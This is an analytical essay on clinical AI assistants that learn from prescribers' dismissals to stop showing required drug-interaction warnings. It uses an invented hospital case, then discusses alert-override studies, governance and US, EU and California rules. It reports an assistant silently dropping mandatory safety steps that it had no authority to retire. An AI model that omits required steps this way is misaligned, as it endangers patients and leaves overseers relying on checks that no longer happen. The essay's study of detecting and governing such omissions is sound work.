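The hospital can also compare the warning with an equally disliked step that is *shielded* from learning, meaning that the vendor excludes reactions to it from training. If they decline together, a shared fault is more likely. The comparison works best when the steps use the same screen and data. Even then, the assistant may apply what it learned from the warning to the shielded step.

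| Cause | When the drop starts | What restores the step | Greatest where dislike was greatest? | Equally disliked, shielded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned omission in the weights | After an update trained on reactions | Old weights, or retraining without the reactions | Usually | Usually hold |
| Learned omission in memory | After a user objects | Deleting the saved note | Yes, by user | Usually hold |
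| Model update for other reasons | At the release | Old weights, but not retraining without the reactions | Only by chance | May fall too |
| Edited prompt | At the edit | Old prompt | Perhaps, if complaints led to the edit | Depends on the wording |
| Changed drug code or alert rule | At the change or long afterwards | Correcting the code or rule | Only by chance | Fall if they use the same code or rule |
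| Drift in patients or data | Often gradually, with no release | Repairing the data or recalibrating the model | Perhaps, if busy wards cause both | Fall if they use the same data |
| Longer conversations | When users' habits change | Starting a new conversation | Only by chance | May fall too |
| Changed judge | When the judge changes | Old judge | Only by chance | Scores may fall, but the count of displayed warnings holds |

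### A drop with two causes

Suppose the invented hospital's performance rate falls from 98% to 78% in one week. Three changes went live the previous Sunday night: a new version of the assistant trained partly on February's dismissals, a shorter prompt, and new codes in the drug database. Because they went live together, the date of the drop doesn't show which of them caused it.

The hospital sorts the listed drugs into four groups by how often prescribers dismissed their warnings in February. Each group has 250 orders a week and had a performance rate of 98% before the change.

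| Drug group | Warnings dismissed in February | Performance rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50% |
| B | 96% | 75% |
| C | 93% | 91% |
| D | 88% | 96% |

Learning would produce this pattern. But one drug in group A, with 50 orders a week, has had no warnings since Sunday, and its code is one of those that changed. Without that drug, the group's rate is 62.5% (125 warnings for 200 orders), which is still the lowest of the four.

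The hospital and its vendor then replay the week's 1,000 orders with different components restored.

| What they restore or correct | Performance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| Old prompt | 78% |
| Drug code | 81% |
| Old weights | 93% |
| Old weights and drug code | 98% |

The prompt made no difference. Correcting the code recovers 3 percentage points and restoring the old weights recovers 15, but doing both recovers 20. The extra 2 points come from warnings on orders for the drug whose code changed. The new version would have omitted many of these warnings even with the correct code, so neither repair alone restores them.

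Something other than dismissals could still explain why the assistant gives fewer warnings with the new weights. With the drug code corrected, the vendor repeats the update three times with the real reactions, three times without them and three times with the reactions shuffled. The performance rate is about 81% with the real reactions and 97% in each of the other two conditions. Prescribers dismiss the assistant's allergy warning just as often, but the vendor had kept reactions to it out of training, and its performance rate stayed at 98%. Training on dismissals therefore caused most of the drop, and the changed code caused most of the rest.

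If the hospital had stopped after the dose-response check, it might have blamed training for everything and left the drug code broken, while finding only the code problem would have caused it to miss the larger cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the root cause before deciding whether to retrain, and here retraining wouldn't have corrected the drug code.

### Testing without access to the supplier's model

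Wright and colleagues could examine the Brigham software's source code because the hospital had developed it. They note that investigators at hospitals with commercial software would probably need the vendor's help. The same applies to an assistant built on a supplier's model.

A deployer can still run many of the tests alone. The hospital controls its drug codes and alert rules, and probably its prompt, so it can restore earlier versions of each. It can inspect saved memories if the product gives access to them, compare new conversations with long ones, and rescore anchors to check the judge. Its own records are enough for the dose-response check if they include the dismissals from before the drop. In the worked example, the hospital could have found the changed code, ruled out the prompt and seen that omissions followed dislike. But it could not have shown that the reactions, rather than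 another part of the update, had changed the weights.

Restoring old weights requires the supplier to keep the earlier version available, and only someone who can train the model can repeat an update without users' reactions. The deployer's contract should cover both, and should require a dated notice of every release. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise buyers of clinical AI to ask where the training labels came from. Buyers of an adaptive assistant should ask whether the labels include users' reactions and, if so, which users'.

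If the hospital also controls which reactions it sends to the supplier, it can run an experiment. Before the assistant starts learning, the hospital could randomly choose 10 of 20 listed drugs and withhold all dismissals of their warnings. Suppose the 10 largest falls in the performance rate later occur for exactly the 10 drugs whose dismissals it did send. Chance alone would produce that result about once in 185,000 trials. If the rates fell equally for all 20 drugs, the cause might be a shared fault, or the assistant might have generalised from the dismissals it received.

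Withholding dismissals after the warnings have disappeared is a much weaker test. The assistant may have no reason to start warning again, so the warning rate could stay low even if dismissals caused the original drop. While it investigates the cause, the hospital can protect patients by having the ordering software display and log the missing warnings.

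## Judging whether an omission is acceptable

Once the hospital knows why its warnings stopped, it still has to decide which ones to restore. Some required steps do little good, and an assistant that drops them may have improved care. But a useless step can still be mandatory, so the hospital also has to ask who has the authority to remove it.

The case for omitting steps is strong. Clinicians override most alerts, often correctly, and alert fatigue can make them miss the few that matter. According to a summary of Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, on the US patient-safety site PSNet, drug alerts may help clinicians follow recommended treatments but "have yet to improve clinical outcomes". If an assistant learned to hide only the useless alerts, patients and prescribers would benefit.

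### Were the overrides right?

Researchers have tested part of this argument by reading patients' charts to judge whether clinicians were right to override alerts. In an outpatient study led by Karen Nanji, reviewers examined 600 of the 82,889 overridden alerts and judged 53% of the overrides appropriate on average.

That average combines types of alert with very different results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies and lists Nanji's results by type. The last column here is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the reviewers considered inappropriate.

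| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. An assistant that learned only from override rates would treat the two alerts alike. It would also drop the kidney alert while keeping the duplicate-drug alert, which clinicians handled well.

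Whether an override is judged appropriate depends heavily on who sets the standard. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as Nanji's study, and judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with Nanji's 12%. Its sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, which is unlikely to explain the higher figure. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of interaction-alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but each study wrote its own criteria. A hospital that wants to know whether its prescribers dismiss warnings correctly should therefore review its own overrides, using criteria written beforehand.

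An alert can be useful even when overriding it is appropriate. One of the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding was "will monitor", which reviewers accepted when monitoring was a suitable response. Some of those clinicians may have planned the monitoring because of the alert.

There is much less evidence about harm. Only five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and Poly and colleagues list an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five. In one comparison, 16.5 events followed every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones. The difference could be exaggerated, because reviewers may be more likely to judge an override inappropriate when they can see that the patient was harmed.

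Appropriate overrides can still account for much of the harm because they often outnumber inappropriate ones. If 80 of 100 overrides were appropriate, those rates would give about 2.2 events after the appropriate overrides and 3.3 after the other 20. Among the inappropriate overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 34 put the patient at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 at risk of heart damage.

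Dismissals are a poor guide to an alert's worth, because prescribers dismiss alerts partly for being inconvenient and don't bear the risk themselves. A programmer who turns off code suggestions gives up only a personal convenience, but a prescriber who overrides a warning makes a decision about one patient and is accountable for it. If an assistant learns from that override to omit the warning, it withholds it for other patients, whose prescribers have made no such decision.

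### Weighing time, distraction and harm

Prescribers at the invented hospital spend about 2.8 hours a week on its 1,000 warnings, at ten seconds each. The warnings prevent serious harm to two patients a week, so preventing each harm takes about 83 minutes of prescribers' time, which almost any hospital would accept.

Clinicians' time alone would change the verdict only if the harm rate were far lower. Weingart's panel estimated a rate of one serious harm per 2,700 real alerts. If these warnings had the same rate, preventing each serious harm would take 7.5 hours of clinicians' time. If the hospital were willing to use 100 hours to prevent one, the warnings would be worth the time unless the rate fell below one in 36,000.

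Distraction is a better reason to remove warnings. Suppose the hospital's other alerts would prevent ten serious harms a week without distraction, and every 100 interaction warnings distract prescribers enough to reduce that number by 0.05. Showing all 1,000 warnings then leads to 0.5 serious harms a week that the other alerts would have prevented. Suppose also that the hospital could write a better-targeted rule, perhaps by checking recent blood tests, that showed only 300 warnings and kept 95% of the benefit of showing all 1,000.

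| Warnings shown each week | Prescribers' time | Net harms prevented if 1 warning in 500 prevents one | Net harms prevented if 1 in 2,700 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.50 | −0.13 |
| The 100 most valuable | 17 minutes | 1.15 | 0.17 |
| 300 chosen by the better rule | 50 minutes | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row assumes, as before, that the 100 most valuable warnings provide 60% of the benefit. At the higher harm rate, cutting back to those 100 would still be a mistake. At the lower rate, showing all 1,000 does slightly more harm than showing none. The better rule gives the best result at both rates.

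The result depends on how much harm distraction causes, which hospitals rarely know. The SmartCDS pilot was too small and too short to measure it. If one harm is prevented per 500 warnings, showing them all is better than showing none unless the distraction leads to more than two of the ten harms that other alerts would otherwise prevent. If one harm is prevented per 2,700 warnings, that limit falls to about 0.37 harms.

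The same arithmetic applies to the 400 warnings the assistant learned to omit. Leaving them out saves prescribers 67 minutes a week and prevents 0.2 harms by reducing distraction. If the omitted warnings are as useful as the rest, omitting them also allows 0.8 harms that they would have prevented, so the omission is a failure. It would be an improvement only if those warnings prevented fewer than one serious harm per 2,000 warnings.

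By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 6,000 of these cases in which the warning prevented no harm to show that the rate is that low. Collecting them takes 15 weeks if the hospital restores the warnings, runs the assistant's filter silently and has pharmacists review all 400 cases a week.

Sometimes a hospital can remove unnecessary alerts without losing the required step. The Mayo Clinic screening by Al Wahsh and colleagues included an alert asking doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared when doctors mistakenly entered the process before pharmacists had finished their part. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but it relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list rather than the reason for admission. In both cases, a better trigger could spare staff many interruptions. An assistant trained on dismissals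 would probably show the alerts less often, even for patients who needed them.

### Who may retire a step

Suppose the hospital's review finds that 300 of the 400 omitted warnings are worthless. The assistant was mostly right about them, but it had no authority to drop them. The hospital's medication-safety committee wrote the rule and is responsible for changing it. If a statute requires the step, only the legislature or a regulator with power to grant exemptions can remove the duty.

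A committee may know of reasons for a step that its immediate users don't. A Vanderbilt committee, for example, kept the naloxone prompt because of state law. Other staff may also depend on a step in ways that its immediate users can't see. If the hospital's pharmacists assume that every prescriber has seen the interaction warning, they may check those orders less carefully. A committee that retires the warning openly can tell the pharmacists, but if the assistant drops it, they go on relying on a check that no longer happens.

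The record of a decision to retire a step should include the step and its trigger, the evidence against the step, the person or committee that decided, and the date. It should also include what replaces the step and what would bring it back. Staff who count required steps can then remove the retired trigger from their tally, so that the control chart doesn't show a failure. Such a record would have spared the investigators of the lead-testing alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital much of their work.

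Committees are slow, and a bad rule does harm while it stays in place. At the lower harm rate in the table, a six-month delay in retiring all 1,000 warnings would take 72 hours of prescribers' time and cause about 13 serious harms through distraction, roughly three more than the warnings would prevent. That is a good reason to let one named person, such as the chief pharmacist, suspend a hospital rule for a few weeks while the committee considers it, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to a system that can't explain it and doesn't announce it.

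*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists decision rights, routes for raising problems and accountability for safety among the things a hospital has to organise. It concludes that individual staff members' digital skills can't make up for unclear accountability. Clear accountability is more pressing with an adaptive assistant, because the assistant will keep changing the hospital's practice even if no one is responsible for noticing the changes.

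### Grades of required step

A hospital can decide in advance how many omissions of each step it will tolerate and what it will do when there are more, since it can't respond to every missing message as an emergency. The percentages in the four-grade scheme below are suggestions that each deployer would need to adjust.

| Grade | Example | Who may retire the step | Tolerated omissions | Response above the limit |
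|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required by law | A notice that a statute prescribes | Legislature or regulator | None | Restore the step at once, identify everyone affected, and check whether the law requires a report |
| Prevents serious harm | Interaction warning for a risky drug | Medication-safety committee | 2%, from technical faults only | Restore the step within a day, roll back the update and review the affected patients |
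| Improves routine care | Vaccine reminder | The clinical department | 10%, unless the department agrees to more | Correct the assistant at its next update and check which patients missed out |
| Open to tuning | Suggestion of a cheaper drug | The product team | No fixed limit | Review the rate every month |

A limit of "none" means that somebody investigates every software fault, though it can't prevent them all. For warnings in the second grade, the 2% allowance covers only the time-outs that the hospital already expects. It excludes learned omissions of any size because they may grow with the next update. The hospital needs the tests of cause described earlier to distinguish learned omissions from time-outs.

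The limits should also apply within groups of patients, drugs and prescribers, because the overall rate can be within the limits even when one prescriber no longer gets any warnings.

The hypothetical hospital's assistant omits 40% of its warnings, 20 times the second grade's limit. The hospital should first restore all 400 warnings, including the 300 that turned out to be worthless, and then ask the committee to narrow the rule. SmartCDS hid a slightly larger share of its vaccine reminders, but its designers had agreed on the cut-off with clinical staff, so its omissions would have been within the limit under this scheme.

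A step's grade should depend on the harm that follows when it is missing, never on how often users dismiss it. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a similar proposal for changes to clinical AI that result from an AI judge's scores. They would require more evidence when a change could do more harm, affects more patients and decisions, or is harder to reverse. Before a change goes live, they would also set the criteria for reversing it, so that a team can't relax them after seeing the results. Lowering a step's grade should require the same authority as retiring the step, or a vendor could make an omission acceptable by reclassifying the step.

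### Device rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they will have.

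Plans are optional, but the FDA expects them to be specific. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the previous version of the recommendations, officials advised manufacturers to set clear boundaries for automatic updates. In their example, a plan lets the manufacturer of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers retrain the system to work faster, as long as its sensitivity and specificity don't fall below set levels.

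If the hospital's assistant counted as a device, its vendor could write a similar plan. The plan could allow retraining on prescribers' reactions to change the wording and layout of warnings, provided that the assistant still completed the step for at least 98% of orders for listed drugs. An update that lowered the rate to 60% would fall outside the plan, and the vendor would probably need a new submission before releasing it. A plan that let the assistant learn whatever prescribers prefer would be hard to reconcile with the FDA's advice to list a few changes that the manufacturer can test.

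The assistant may not count as a device, because Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. One condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations (quoted in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

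That condition makes sense for a warning on a screen, since the prescriber can read the reasons and disagree. But a prescriber can't review the basis of a warning that never appears. Software could therefore qualify for the exclusion because clinicians can check its advice, and then omit a warning without their being able to check that omission. The American Hospital Association wants any new monitoring standards to exempt excluded software, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It argues that monitoring lower-risk tools would divert attention from riskier ones. The exemption is reasonable for a scheduling tool, but it would be a poor rule for an assistant that can learn to withhold drug warnings.

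In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. It therefore creates no duties for now, but it is the clearest indication of what the agency is considering. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA would test whether a device recognises and escalates emergencies. Both too little and too much escalation would count as failures, so an assistant couldn't pass by warning about everything.

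The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release captures only one version of a model at one time. Learned omissions support that argument, because no test before release can detect something the assistant hasn't yet learned. One monitoring option in the paper is for independent clinicians to review samples of real inputs and outputs. To find omissions, the hospital would need to sample from orders, because a sample of the warnings that appeared would never include one.

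Current quality rules may also fit adaptive systems badly. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that these rules require a manufacturer to verify a released device again when its design changes, but a generative system may change continuously or drift without a distinct modification. For example, a note in the assistant's memory that a certain doctor needs no warnings can change its behavior without a new version being released. Lenz adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept weaker evidence before release in exchange for data collected later.

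### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with systems that keep learning. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. The Act calls the supplier of a system its *provider*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed most of these duties.

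| Duty | Who has it | Start date for AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system to log events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs (Article 15) | Provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 August 2028 |
| Collect and analyse data on performance after release (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert |

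For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, the first three duties start on 2 December 2027.

For the last row, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reports that the duties to monitor products and report serious incidents already apply to providers of AI in regulated products. But the EU has postponed until 2028 the rules that classify those systems as high-risk, and it isn't clear how a provider should comply with a duty that depends on that classification.

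Article 15 comes closest to covering learned omissions. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to address feedback loops in which possibly biased outputs influence later inputs. An assistant that stops showing a warning also stops receiving reactions to it, which looks like such a loop. A provider might reply that a missing warning is not a biased output. No court or regulator has had to decide this, since the article doesn't yet apply.

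The logging duty will help investigators, but the assistant's own log still can't replace an independent tally of orders.

Like the FDA, the Act lets a provider specify in advance how a system may change as it learns. Changes described in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification. A provider is unlikely to have listed the loss of a safety warning among them, so a large learned omission might require a new assessment.

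Cuatrecasas explains that a model on the market before the new requirements start to apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. It is unclear how much learned change would end this exemption for an assistant that retrains every few hours.

### Notices that a statute requires

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, creates required steps for companion chatbots. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service.

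Training a system on engagement rewards it for dropping the break reminder, because the reminder succeeds when the user leaves. The reminder's trigger is simple, so the operator can display it with an ordinary timer instead of the learned model. The suicide protocol is harder to protect this way because someone or something has to interpret what the user wrote. A model could still make the referral whenever it detected a crisis, but learn to detect fewer crises.

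The law lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that omitted the reminder would find it hard to defend the omission with data showing that users disliked it, because the legislature presumably knew that many of them would.

The AI Act has a simpler requirement that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that this duty has applied to new chatbots since 2 August 2026, even though the high-risk rules were delayed. Neither law requires an AI system to say "I am not a doctor", the statement whose decline the medical disclaimer studies examined.

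### Supplier or deployer?

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device has the main responsibility. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if it is built on another company's model. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes in such a model. MedTech Dive reports that, under the FDA's discussion paper, manufacturers would also be responsible for monitoring after release, although clinicians and hospitals might have a role.

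Under the AI Act, the provider must design the system properly and track its performance, while the deployer must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. Under SB 243, the duties fall on the operator that makes the chatbot available, whoever built the underlying model.

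None of these rules clearly settles who is to blame when a deployer's own users have taught the system to omit a step. In the invented hospital, the vendor chose to train on dismissals and failed to penalise omissions. The hospital's prescribers supplied the dismissals, and its managers could have counted the missing warnings. If the vendor pooled reactions from 20 hospitals, the system could omit a warning about a patient because prescribers at other hospitals disliked such warnings.

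The vendor and the hospital should each be responsible for what they control. The vendor should be responsible for the reward, the weights and the tests before each release, and the hospital for its alert rules, its staff's edits to the prompt, and comparing warnings with orders. Responsibility for the assistant's memory is harder to assign, because the vendor designs it and the hospital's users fill it. A contract can divide costs between the vendor and the hospital and require the vendor to disclose which reactions it trains on, but it can't remove the legal duties either has to an injured patient or a regulator.

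The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. That should make it harder for a supplier to argue that the assistant was safe when it left the company. The hospital will still face questions about why nobody noticed that 400 warnings a week had stopped.
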